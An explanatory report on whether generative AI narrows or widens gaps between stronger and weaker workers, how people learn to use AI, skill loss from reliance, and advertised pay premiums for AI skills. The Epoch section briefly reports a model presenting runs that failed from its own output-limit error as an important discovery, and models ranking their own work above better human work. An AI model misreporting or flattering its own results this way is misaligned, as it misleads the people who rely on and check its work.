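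An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba suggests that AI can also narrow a gap by making the best workers worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents, all in the job for less than a year, who answered customers' questions about refunds, exchanges and deliveries by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a random 2,895 of them an assistant built on its Qwen models. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and what to do about it. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

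The researchers sorted agents into fifths by the ratings customers had given them before the experiment, on a scale of one to five.

| Agents, by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Average rating before | Average rating with the assistant | Estimated effect of having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
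| Middle fifth | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Top fifth | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

The weakest agents used the assistant about twice as often as the strongest and seem to have gained far more from it. Their chats became about 6% shorter, and their customers became much less likely to give one or two stars, while customers of the top fifth of agents became more likely to do so.

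Some of this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose all agents are equally good, but each month half of them average a rating of 4 and the other half a 3, purely by luck. If we label the agents strong or weak based on one month's ratings, both groups will average 3.5 the next month. The weak agents will seem to have improved by half a point and the strong ones to have declined by the same amount, even if AI had no effect.

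Random assignment solves this problem if researchers compare weak agents who have the assistant with weak agents who don't, because luck affects both groups in the same way. Ni and colleagues' regression adjusts for differences between agents and between days, but it doesn't appear to let each fifth's ratings drift separately. Its estimates are also fairly close to the raw changes in the table. The estimates for the five groups average 0.15 points, yet the effect across all agents was only 0.04. The lowest fifth therefore probably contributed few of the ratings, and luck most distorts averages based on few ratings. The true gain for the weakest agents could be well below 0.81.

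The decline among the best agents has some support from two measures that the researchers didn't use to sort agents by skill. The share of the best agents' customers who came back with the same problem within three days rose by about 0.9 percentage points. These agents also replied more slowly late in a chat, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. Agents handle two or three chats at once, and the top agents seem to have spent more time away from each customer when they used the assistant. About half the time they left a chat, they did so to handle the start of another. Ni and colleagues found no sign that top agents had harder cases or trusted the assistant too much. Their explanation is plausible, but the increase in time away was only weakly significant. The "top" agents were also the best of the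 newcomers, so the result may not apply to people with ten years' experience.

Better ratings didn't mean that agents solved more problems. The assistant made no difference to how many customers came back within three days, either overall or for the weakest agents. Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges hadn't changed, so agents had no new solutions to offer. The assistant narrowed the gap in customer satisfaction and, to some extent, in speed, but there is little sign that weaker agents became better at resolving complaints.

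### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* found the opposite pattern among small businesses. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 business owners in Kenya and gave a random half of them an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The rest received a business training guide. Owners could ask the adviser anything, and one coffee seller asked how to politely refuse to sell on credit.

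The adviser had no clear effect on average revenues and profits. But it raised revenues and profits by about 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing better than most beforehand, and lowered them by nearly 10% for the others. The loss was statistically significant, while the gain fell just short of the usual threshold. Regression to the mean shouldn't explain this split, because it would have made weaker businesses look better over time, and the researchers compared them with other weak businesses that had no adviser.

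Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, as the researchers explain in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. What differed was the advice they acted on. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or spend more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. The owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to people who were waiting. (A summary on ICTworks, a website about technology in developing countries, reported instead that weaker owners had asked about harder problems.)

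The researchers randomised access to the adviser but not what owners did with its advice, so their explanation is less certain than the result. Weaker owners may have recognised the better ideas but lacked the money to buy gaming accessories. A price cut may also do more damage to a business that is barely breaking even. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to have mattered much. According to Otis and colleagues, 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least weekly, and the adviser's effect on them wasn't significantly different. (The magazine article says that 80% had never used any generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with this figure.)

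David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to complement AI. Whether the AI adviser was worth having depended on this complementary knowledge, as this report calls it. Holtz also mentioned some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap, and thought that with a few changes, the adviser would probably benefit most people.

### Consultants beyond the model's ability

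People often cite *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) alongside the Kenyan study, but it shows something different. It reports an experiment with GPT-4 involving 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that the model could do well, AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker consultants. Those who started in the bottom half improved by about 43%, and those in the top half by 17%.

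The researchers also chose a task that looked similar but was beyond the model's ability. Consultants who used AI performed an average of 19 percentage points worse on that task, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*. Some of the model's wrong answers looked credible and could mislead even highly skilled people.

We can tell from this average that AI did harm, but not that it widened the gap. If AI misled strong and weak consultants equally often, both groups would do worse and the gap would stay the same. If strong consultants got nearly everything right without AI, and both groups copied the same wrong answer with it, the gap would shrink. We would need separate results for strong and weak consultants to know whether the gap widened, shrank or stayed the same.

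The study came out in a journal in 2026, but its results first appeared in September 2023 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a task beyond its ability may well be easy for a current model. The Kenyan adviser also used GPT-4, so both results are better evidence of what happens when AI gives unreliable help than of where today's models are unreliable.

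### Does reliability explain the difference?

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, propose a way to reconcile these findings. They use the term *judgement burden* for the expertise someone needs to tell good AI output from bad before using it. In their account, AI narrows the gap when it reliably supplies expertise that weaker workers lack, or when someone else has already checked its output. It widens the gap when output varies in quality and workers have to check it themselves, because weaker workers are worse at checking.

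In an invented example, an AI gives two shop owners the same ten suggestions. Each good one adds $100 to monthly profit, and each bad one takes $100 away. The weaker owner can't tell the good ones from the bad and follows all ten. The stronger owner rejects every bad suggestion and was already doing all but two of the good ones.

| Good suggestions out of ten | Weaker owner's change in profit | Stronger owner's change in profit | Effect on the gap |
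|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +$800 | +$200 | Narrows by $600 |
| 6 | +$200 | +$200 | No change |
| 4 | −$200 | +$200 | Widens by $400 |

The owners are the same in every row, and only the quality of the advice changes. If this is roughly right, a tool that widens the gap today could narrow it once the model improves. Giving the model more information might also improve its advice. The assistant in Argentina had the full report on the business, while the Kenyan adviser had only what owners told it.

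Dang and Nguyen tried to test their idea at a British university. A tutor checked AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides for one half of an economics course before students received them. Students' marks on that half of the exam were 2.34 points higher, out of 50, than the other half of the course and the previous year's results would predict. About three quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. This fits their idea, but no group received the same materials unchecked. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that weaker students might have gained as much from any extra materials. The average gain also became less certain when they left out the lowest marks from the year before.

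Alibaba's results fit this theory only partly. Agents there had to decide which suggestions to accept, and the weakest were barely selective. They used 40% of the suggestions that matched the problem they finally recorded and 37% of those that didn't, yet their ratings still rose. That makes sense if a wrong suggestion did little damage because the customer could correct it. But the strongest agents were hardly more selective, using 20% of matching suggestions and 16% of the others. The theory also doesn't explain why they got worse, since people who need no help should gain little rather than lose. To explain that, we need something like Ni and colleagues' account of a disrupted routine.

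Research on programmers is harder to reconcile. In the three experiments with coding assistants, less experienced developers gained more. But Cruces and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers, by Daniotti and co-authors, which found that the gains went mostly to experienced ones. Beginners may do well with help on small, well-defined tasks, while experienced developers are better at judging larger pieces of generated code. The developers in the experiments may also have differed in other ways from those in the 2026 study. The randomized experiments are better evidence of cause, but they may be weaker evidence of how people use AI when they can choose what to do with it.

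The best test would give the same workers the same kind of task and randomly vary only how reliable the AI's advice was, or whether an expert had checked it. If the theory is right, the tool should narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers in one group and widen it in the other.

#### When AI does the whole job

In most of these studies, AI made suggestions and a person did the rest. An AI *agent* carries out a whole task, so the user may see only the finished work. If that work is reliably good, the user's own skill at the task hardly matters, and the gap should almost disappear, but if it is often wrong, users need to know enough to notice the errors.

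In the Argentina experiment, most people let the assistant write the entire reply. The task had a clear question and the assistant had all the facts, which may explain why the gap nearly closed. Running a business is much more open-ended. The Kenya study describes how an earlier AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, sold items at a loss and gave products away when its developer, Anthropic, let it run a small vending business in the company's office. An owner who knew the trade would presumably have stepped in sooner than one who didn't.

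The gap between stronger and weaker workers may widen at some stages of AI's improvement and narrow at others. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which inequality doesn't have to rise or fall steadily as AI gets better. Agents could at first help mainly the people who can catch their mistakes, then help everyone else more as the mistakes become rarer. Someone would still have to decide what the agent should do, and a weak business owner might choose an unwise price cut, even if the agent carried it out perfectly.

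### From smaller gaps to more equal pay

Althoff and Reichardt forecast what levelling would do to wages across the whole economy. In the middle of their three scenarios for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. If the higher earner made four times as much as the lower earner before AI, they would make about three times as much afterwards.

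The fall in inequality depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI simplifies tasks. Without this simplification, AI in their model would slightly increase inequality. The model gives workers and tasks a level from 1 to 7 for each of several skills, such as mathematical or verbal skill. A worker whose skill is below what the task requires loses productivity, which gets multiplied by:

exp(−0.044 × s²)

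A worker who is two levels short in one skill has a productivity multiplier of about 0.84, a loss of 16%. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, the worker is only one level short and the multiplier rises to 0.957, a loss of about 4%. The worker's productivity on that task rises by about 14%. Someone who already met the requirement gains nothing. Simplification in this model can therefore only help underqualified workers, so its levelling effect follows from how it is defined.

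Estimates of how much AI will simplify tasks come mostly from AI models. Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models to rate the skills each task requires with and without AI, and the most common rating in the middle scenario was a drop of one level. They checked these ratings against job advertisements. Since 2022, the expertise employers ask for has fallen in the occupations where the ratings predict more simplification, compared with other occupations. This gives the ratings some support, but advertisements can change for other reasons, such as a weak job market in those occupations.

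Althoff and Reichardt justify the assumption with experiments in which AI narrowed the gap between workers, including those on support agents and consultants and the one in Argentina, so their forecast isn't separate evidence that AI narrows the gap. If more work turns out to be like running a shop in Kenya, AI could effectively raise the skill that some tasks require, because workers would also need to recognise bad advice. The model allows for higher skill requirements, and would then predict less equal wages.

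In the model, simplification also lowers average skill, because people learn by doing tasks slightly above their level and easier tasks teach them less. Occupations that become easier attract more workers, which holds down pay. Autor and Thompson found something similar for inventory clerks.

These forecasts also assume that everyone uses AI. At Alibaba, the weakest agents used it most, but their employer had put it on their screens, and they could send a suggestion with one click. Across the American workforce, less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting AI that is higher for these workers, the ratio between high and low pay falls by 15% instead of 24%, and the average wage gain falls from 28% to 0.3%.

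## Do people get better at using AI with practice, and does the skill survive new models?

If less skilled workers take up AI later than others, it matters how quickly they can catch up. Someone who starts a year late loses little if people can learn most of the skill in a few weeks. If people keep improving for years, early users could build a lead that late starters never overcome. Or each new model might make earlier practice worthless, so that everyone starts again.

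### Six months with Claude

The largest study of this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and can see how people use them. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often.

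Experienced and newer users asked for different things, which might explain the gap between them. The requests with the most experienced users included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for startups, while newer users were more likely to want haikus, sports scores or ideas for party food. The researchers therefore compared people making the same narrow kind of request, such as a financial analysis of a particular company, and the gap fell to about three points. It rose to four when they also accounted for people's choice of Claude model, their country, and what they were using Claude for.

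Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, which is a weak measure of results. A user who accepts a wrong answer and leaves satisfied may look successful. Users who say clearly what they want also make it easier to tell whether they got it, so part of the difference could come from how readable the conversations were.

Even with a perfect measure, selection could explain the pattern. People who signed up early may have been more technical, and so better at this kind of work from the start. People who got poor results may also have quit, and the data contain only those who stayed. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half explain themselves well and succeed in 75% of their conversations, and the other half succeed in 55%, for an average of 65%. Over six months, five people from the first half and 35 from the second quit. The remaining 60 succeed 70% of the time, five points better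 than a new group of 100, even though nobody has learned anything. Comparing people with the same task wouldn't reveal this, because both halves could be asking for the same things.

Many users would have to quit for dropout alone to produce the whole difference, so learning may well account for some of it. Longer-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude and less likely to hand over a task and accept whatever came back, the opposite of what Anthropic had expected a year earlier. Researchers would have to follow the same people from the day they signed up to separate learning from selection, which Anthropic expects to be able to do better over time.

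If the difference comes from learning, some of what people learned must have carried over to newer models. The longer-standing users had all signed up by early August 2025, and Anthropic released one new version of its strongest model about three months before the sample was taken and another at about the same time as the sample. But four or five points is a small gain for six months or more.

### Is working well with AI a separate ability?

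Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, studied people given the same few days with AI, so that length of experience mattered less than how well they used it. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and asked them to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use anything except a language model, such as textbooks, videos and friends.

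The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the others averaged 48%. Students gained more from ChatGPT if they started with more *AI interaction competence*, Anand and Idan's term for skill at writing precise prompts, filtering and checking the answers, and refining them over several rounds. Students with better grades gained no more than students with worse ones, and prior knowledge of the subject didn't significantly change the gain. Novices could gain the most, but only if they were good at working with AI.

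It isn't clear how Anand and Idan measured skill with AI, which weakens what looks like strong support for the idea that the skill matters in itself. They list it among the things students rated about themselves before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. If students rated themselves, the result may only mean that people who felt confident with AI learned more from it. This is a bigger problem because the students were studying how chatbots work, which a student who is keen on chatbots probably finds more interesting. More people also dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20, against nine in the group with it), so the students who finished in each group may not have been alike.

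Some of the novices using ChatGPT also got a concept map, a list of the essential topics with a suggested order for studying them. They averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for novices who had ChatGPT alone. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 14 points rather than 22, and the map seemed to help students with little AI skill the most. Neither the higher average nor the extra help for less skilled students was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Anand and Idan report no test of the narrower spread. Another group of novices had to study for four hours a day instead of three, and did no better (37%).

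If the map really did help, some of the students who seemed bad at using AI may mainly have not known what to ask about. The map described what there was to know about language models, which is complementary knowledge, and gave no advice on prompting. A teacher could write it on one page. The extra hour didn't help, which also suggests that more time with a chatbot doesn't do much for users who still don't know what to ask. Anand and Idan recommend that companies run 60- to 90-minute training sessions in using AI, but none of their groups received one.

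#### Two scores for each person

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked more directly whether the people who work well with AI are the same ones who work well alone. They analysed data on 667 people who answered questions with and without a chatbot, using *item response theory*, a method that test designers use to separate how able a person is from how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the chance that a person answers correctly is:

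P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty and θ (theta) is the person's ability when working alone. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann also gave each person a separate ability for working with AI, called κ (kappa). If AI added the same amount to everyone's ability, κ would be unnecessary, because anyone's score with AI would follow from their score without it.

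Two abilities described people's answers clearly better than one did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which re-examines the result, puts the improvement in fit at about five times its standard error. It also notes that people with AI did better even on questions that neither they nor the AI could answer alone, so they weren't just copying. According to Riedl and Weidmann's own summary, GPT-4o raised people's scores by an average of 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, raised them by 23.

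The people who did best with AI tended to be good at working out what others know and think, a skill psychologists call *theory of mind*. This skill made no difference to how well people did alone. Northeastern University, where Riedl works, gives examples of how it affected prompts. Some participants began by typing "Help me answer this question" without giving the question, while others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and asked it to explain as if to a 12-year-old.

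Working well with AI seems to be a partly separate skill from working well alone. But it isn't obviously specific to AI, and may be similar to a teacher's skill at helping a student who is stuck.

### Practice without much improvement

People who have used AI more don't always use it better. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write a short story and another 400 write a sales pitch for a camera. A random half of the participants in each study could use an assistant based on GPT-5 mini however they liked. Some participants competed for originality bonuses, and others could earn a bonus for technical quality.

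Afterwards, participants rated their experience with AI. The more experienced ones sent more prompts and spent longer on them, but Jo and Raghavan read the prompts and found no substantial difference in sophistication. The experienced users also kept more of the AI's wording. Their writing was more alike as a result, because the AI tends to give everyone similar drafts (many of its stories began with somebody waking up). In the story task, people who used little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people who had no AI.

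This doesn't mean that experience made anyone a worse writer. AI raised the technical quality of the writing, as scored by another AI model, so keeping its words may be sensible for someone who just wants a competent pitch. Jo and Raghavan also note that experienced users may have had aims that the study didn't measure. People who like relying on AI presumably use it more, so reliance could have led to experience rather than the reverse. But if months of practice taught people to get original work out of a chatbot, we would expect to see that in this study.

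Students' own accounts of their progress are mixed. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, surveyed 313 university students, recruited across China, in the summer of 2026. The students chose the description that best fitted their progress with AI:

| How the student's skill had developed | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Fast improvement early on, then a plateau | 34% |
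| Steady improvement | 28% |
| Slow at first, then faster | 21% |
| Up and down | 13% |
| Little or no improvement | 3% |

About half the students thought they had improved steadily or were improving faster than before. Only about a third described a plateau, the pattern we would expect if the basics take a few hours and there is little to learn after them. Students reported similar academic benefits whichever path they described, so those who had levelled off didn't seem to be missing much.

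It is hard to judge one's own progress with a tool that is also improving. A student whose essays got better between 2024 and 2026 may credit practice, but a beginner using the 2026 model might do just as well. Two of the 18 students Fan and Liu interviewed attributed turning points in their progress to better AI.

Students were also less likely to say they had got better at judging AI's answers (74%) than at working quickly with it (89%), even though 92% said they checked what it gave them. One student opened the links to make sure that papers existed. Another treated agreement between two AI answers as a check, which is little help if both models make the same mistake. A third, who had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, concluded that judging an answer depends on knowing the field.

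#### Finding out whether the answer was right

One reason people may not get better at judging AI is that they often never find out whether an answer was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax law, for example, may not learn of a mistake until they are audited.

Research on people and AI working together gives this idea some support. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combined 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This can happen when people overrule good answers or accept bad ones, so part of using AI well is knowing when to accept its answer.

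*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed earlier experiments of this kind. People and AI tended to work better together in experiments where people found out how their decisions turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The evidence is tentative, because experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that getting better at using AI depends on how often users find out whether it was right. If so, a programmer who runs the code every few minutes should learn much faster than a manager who asks for strategic advice.

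### From "think step by step" to a plain request

A new model may make what a user has learned unnecessary. The best-known example is the phrase "Let's think step by step", which people used to add to the end of a prompt.

Asking a model to write out its steps, which researchers call *chain-of-thought prompting*, helped because a language model produces its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. Suppose someone asks how many pencils there are in 17 boxes of 24, plus nine loose ones. A model that answers at once has to get 417 in one step. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the boxes therefore hold 408, each step is easy, and all that remains is to add nine.

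The trick improved answers in many settings, but it was never reliable. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested it on pattern-finding puzzles and found no overall gain. On some puzzles GPT-3.5 did better with it, while the stronger GPT-4 did no better or slightly worse. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), researchers added the phrase when asking GPT-4 to predict people's opinions of robots. Sometimes GPT-4 gave no reasons, and sometimes it gave a score and then justified it. When the researchers insisted that it give reasons first, GPT-4 did so, but its scores matched people's less closely than without the trick.

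Developers then built step-by-step reasoning into the models. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem before answering without being asked. Telling one to think step by step adds little, because it already does so. The plus sign in web search became unnecessary in much the same way. Someone who learned the phrase in 2023 had a real advantage on suitable problems for a year or two, but now has almost none.

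*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), an account of a new Claude model, gives an idea of what a good prompt looks like now. Mollick asked the model for the most impressive thing he could share with readers when it launched, and got a finished video from that one request. Apart from telling the model to be "amazingly clever," the prompt used nothing that might count as a special technique. It gave the information a human video maker would also have needed: who Mollick was, who would see the result, that it had to fit inside a post, and what effect it should have.

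This suggests a rough way to tell which skills will last. Tricks that make up for a weakness in the model stop mattering when developers fix it. Telling the model something it has no other way to know stays useful with any model, though better models can reduce the need for this by asking for what is missing, as Teevan wanted, or by finding it in the user's files and email.

#### How quickly knowledge of AI's limits goes out of date

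Experienced users also learn what AI can't do, and this may be the knowledge that goes out of date fastest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks.

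At that rate, time horizons triple in six months and grow tenfold in a year. A user who found in May that a model could just about manage an eight-hour job, and hasn't tried since, should now expect the latest models to manage one of about 25 hours. Old experience can therefore be worse than none, because a beginner who doesn't know that AI used to fail at a task might ask for it, while an experienced user does it by hand.

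The rate doesn't apply to every kind of task. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did much worse on METR's tasks that depend more on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on code and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, which is harder to do with a choice between two research projects.

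### What agents leave to the user

When an agent does the whole task, the user still has to choose the problem, supply information the agent can't find, and check the result. These sound like a manager's jobs, and doing them well depends a good deal on knowing the work.

Checking may become a larger part of the user's job as agents improve. Suppose a job takes a skilled person 27 hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and the person needs three hours to check the result. If the result is wrong, she does the job herself. On average she spends 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 hours, 18% of it on checking. If the agent improves and gets nine jobs in ten right, she spends 3 + 0.1 × 27 = 5.7 hours, more than half of it on checking. Someone who can't check saves even more time, but with the first agent, half of what they hand in is wrong.

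The research group Epoch AI tested how much of its own work AI could do without this help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the standards that an employee's work would have to meet. They stress that this is a failure. If an employee had submitted the same work, their boss would have rejected or revised every piece, and somebody has to find the faults before they can fix them.

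One of the faults shows how much a checker may need to know. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. The mistake isn't visible in the prose, and asking for a clearer report wouldn't remove it. To catch it, a reader has to know that a limit exists and suspect that it caused the missing answers.

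Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Choosing the right model for a job can therefore make a large difference, and users can't always identify it from benchmark scores. But this knowledge, too, lasts only until the next release.

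The models also ranked their own work above better work by people, so asking the same AI whether it did a good job is not a reliable substitute for checking the work.

Some of the checking disappears as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Skill at getting a decent chart from an AI was presumably useful at Epoch not long before. On harder work, the remaining mistakes may be more difficult to spot. Mollick writes that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts. If so, looking for fake references, a habit many users learned from bad experiences, will catch fewer and fewer of the mistakes that matter.

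### Losing the knowledge that checking needs

Relying on AI could also make people worse at checking it, because they need practice both to learn a skill and to keep it. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, concludes that handing mental work over to AI entirely will tend to stop people from learning skills and weaken the skills they already have.

In one experiment, high-school students learned a new mathematical idea with or without AI. Students whose AI would solve the practice problems for them got more of those problems right, but when they later took a test without AI, they did worse than students who had never had it. Another group used an AI tutor designed to find gaps in their knowledge rather than give them answers, and did no worse on the test than students who had never had AI.

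Experts may lose skills too. Cash and colleagues cite a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before an AI detection tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months after it arrived, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study compared different patients at different times, so lost skill may not explain the whole fall. But a doctor who does lose skill is also less likely to notice an adenoma that the AI has missed.

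Search engines seem to do less of this damage. In another experiment in the review, people learned about a topic using either Google or an AI, then advised a friend without help. Those who used AI spent less time learning, learned less, and gave shorter and less helpful advice. The researchers' explanation was that people using Google had to open the links and put the information together themselves, which is slower but teaches them something about the subject.

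The damage from relying on AI depends on what people hand over to it. Cash and colleagues think that basic mental abilities such as attention and working memory are probably more resilient than specific skills. They also cite early evidence that people can learn from AI when they use it for feedback or study its work as an example. A user could therefore get better at prompting while losing knowledge of the subject, or improve in both, depending on how they work.

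The two market analysts show why this may take years to notice. Nadia's eight years as a buyer help her spot a clearance price, and should still help when she uses next year's model. A new analyst who lets an agent write every report from the first day may soon produce as many as Nadia does. But if she never has to work out why a price is so low, she may be no better at it after eight years than when she started.

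## Do employers pay more for skill with AI?

Most of the pay figures for AI skills that made news in 2026 mix people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs. A bank might advertise for an engineer to train a model that detects fraud, and for an accountant who can use a chatbot to check invoices. Both jobs require AI skills, but the engineer's usually take years to learn, and only the accountant's are much like being good at Google.

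### The 62% premium

*The AI Skills Premium* (SUCCESS magazine, July 2026) reported that workers with AI skills earned 62% more than those without them. The magazine told readers they didn't need to build models or write code to benefit.

The 62% figure comes from PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, which the consulting firm published in June 2026. PwC collected over a billion job advertisements from 27 countries, including 449 million from the United States. Within each of 16 sectors, it compared the average pay in 2025 advertisements that asked for at least one AI skill with the average in all the others. The average of the 16 gaps was 62%. The advertisements show what employers offered, which may differ from what workers earned.

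PwC describes this as comparing two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills, but acknowledges that the estimates don't adjust for education, experience or location. It also divided the advertisements only by sector. As with advertisements that mention Excel, much of the gap may therefore be a difference between jobs. This probably helps explain why the gap was widest, at 118%, in consumer markets, where a supermarket chain might hire a few data scientists and many cashiers.

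The 62% applies to what PwC calls "AI specialist jobs", which require advanced skills such as prompt engineering and machine learning. A marketing manager who gets good at using a chatbot hasn't become an AI specialist in this sense, so the figure gives little support to SUCCESS's advice.

The premium also changes suspiciously fast. Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* reports that it rose from 11% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, while advertisements for AI specialists rose from about 112,000 to 180,000. The value of a skill is unlikely to triple in a year, so employers probably advertised a different mix of jobs.

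### The $18,000 premium

The other widely reported figure, a premium of nearly $18,000 for AI skills, was already 15 months old when Human Resources Director reported it in October 2026. Its article, *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren't budging* (2026), covered a webinar at which the staffing firm Randstad had presented data from Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements. Lightcast had first published the figure in *Beyond The Buzz* (2025).

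In the 1.3 billion US job advertisements that Lightcast has collected since 2012, those mentioning at least one AI skill offered 28% more than those mentioning none, or about $18,000 a year. This implies that advertisements without one offered about $64,000. Like PwC's figure, the 28% measures advertised pay. It compares all the advertisements that mention an AI skill with all those that don't, although *Human Resources Director* describes it as a comparison between similar roles.

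Lightcast's list of over 300 AI skills includes robotics and autonomous driving. Among finance job advertisements that mentioned AI, 48% listed machine learning and only 8% listed generative AI. Even the generative AI category mixes building AI with using it, since it covers both ChatGPT and variational autoencoders, a type of neural network.

Advertisements that mentioned two or more AI skills offered up to 43% more. Elizabeth Crofoot, Lightcast's principal economist, told Human Resources Director that many employers add "artificial intelligence" to advertisements to attract applicants, and that the second skill is often more specialised. If so, the increase from 28% to 43% mostly reflects a shift towards specialist jobs. The pay gaps were largest in customer support, sales and manufacturing, where about 1% of advertisements or fewer mentioned AI. The manufacturing advertisements that mention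 AI skills are probably not for assembly workers.

### What matching removes

*AI Skills Salary Premium*, published by the career-change company NextChapter on 4 December 2026, makes a more careful comparison. It uses the midpoint of the pay range stated in live US job advertisements. The median was $195,000 for the 13,222 advertisements that asked for a specific AI skill and $133,000 for the 19,423 that never mentioned AI, a gap of 46.7%. When NextChapter compared advertisements for the same function (such as marketing), seniority and industry, the gap fell to 19.8%, or about $32,000 a year.

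To see why matching matters so much, suppose that AI skills add 20% to advertised pay at every level. Senior jobs pay $150,000 without them and $180,000 with them, and junior jobs pay $80,000 and $96,000. If eight in ten of the advertisements that ask for AI skills are for senior jobs, but only two in ten of the others are, then the first group averages $163,200 and the second $94,000. The raw gap is 74%, while the gap between jobs at the same level is 20%.

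A still larger figure comes from LinkedIn. Burleigh (2026), in *Workers feared AI would kill jobs. Instead, it could boost their paychecks*, reported that LinkedIn found average pay of about $177,000 in US advertisements for AI jobs and about $80,000 in others. All of these figures measure advertised pay:

| Source | Pay gap | Comparison group for advertisements that ask for AI skills |
|---|---|---|
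| LinkedIn, reported by Burleigh | 121% | Advertisements for other jobs |
| PwC | 62% | Other advertisements in the same sector |
| NextChapter, unmatched | 46.7% | Advertisements that never mention AI |
| Lightcast | 28% | All advertisements with no AI skill |
| NextChapter, matched | 19.8% | Advertisements that never mention AI, for the same function, level and industry |

Only NextChapter's two figures come from the same set of advertisements, so the other differences in the table aren't all due to matching. Even NextChapter's fall from 46.7% to 19.8% may be partly due to leaving out groups that couldn't be matched because they didn't have at least 30 advertisements on each side.

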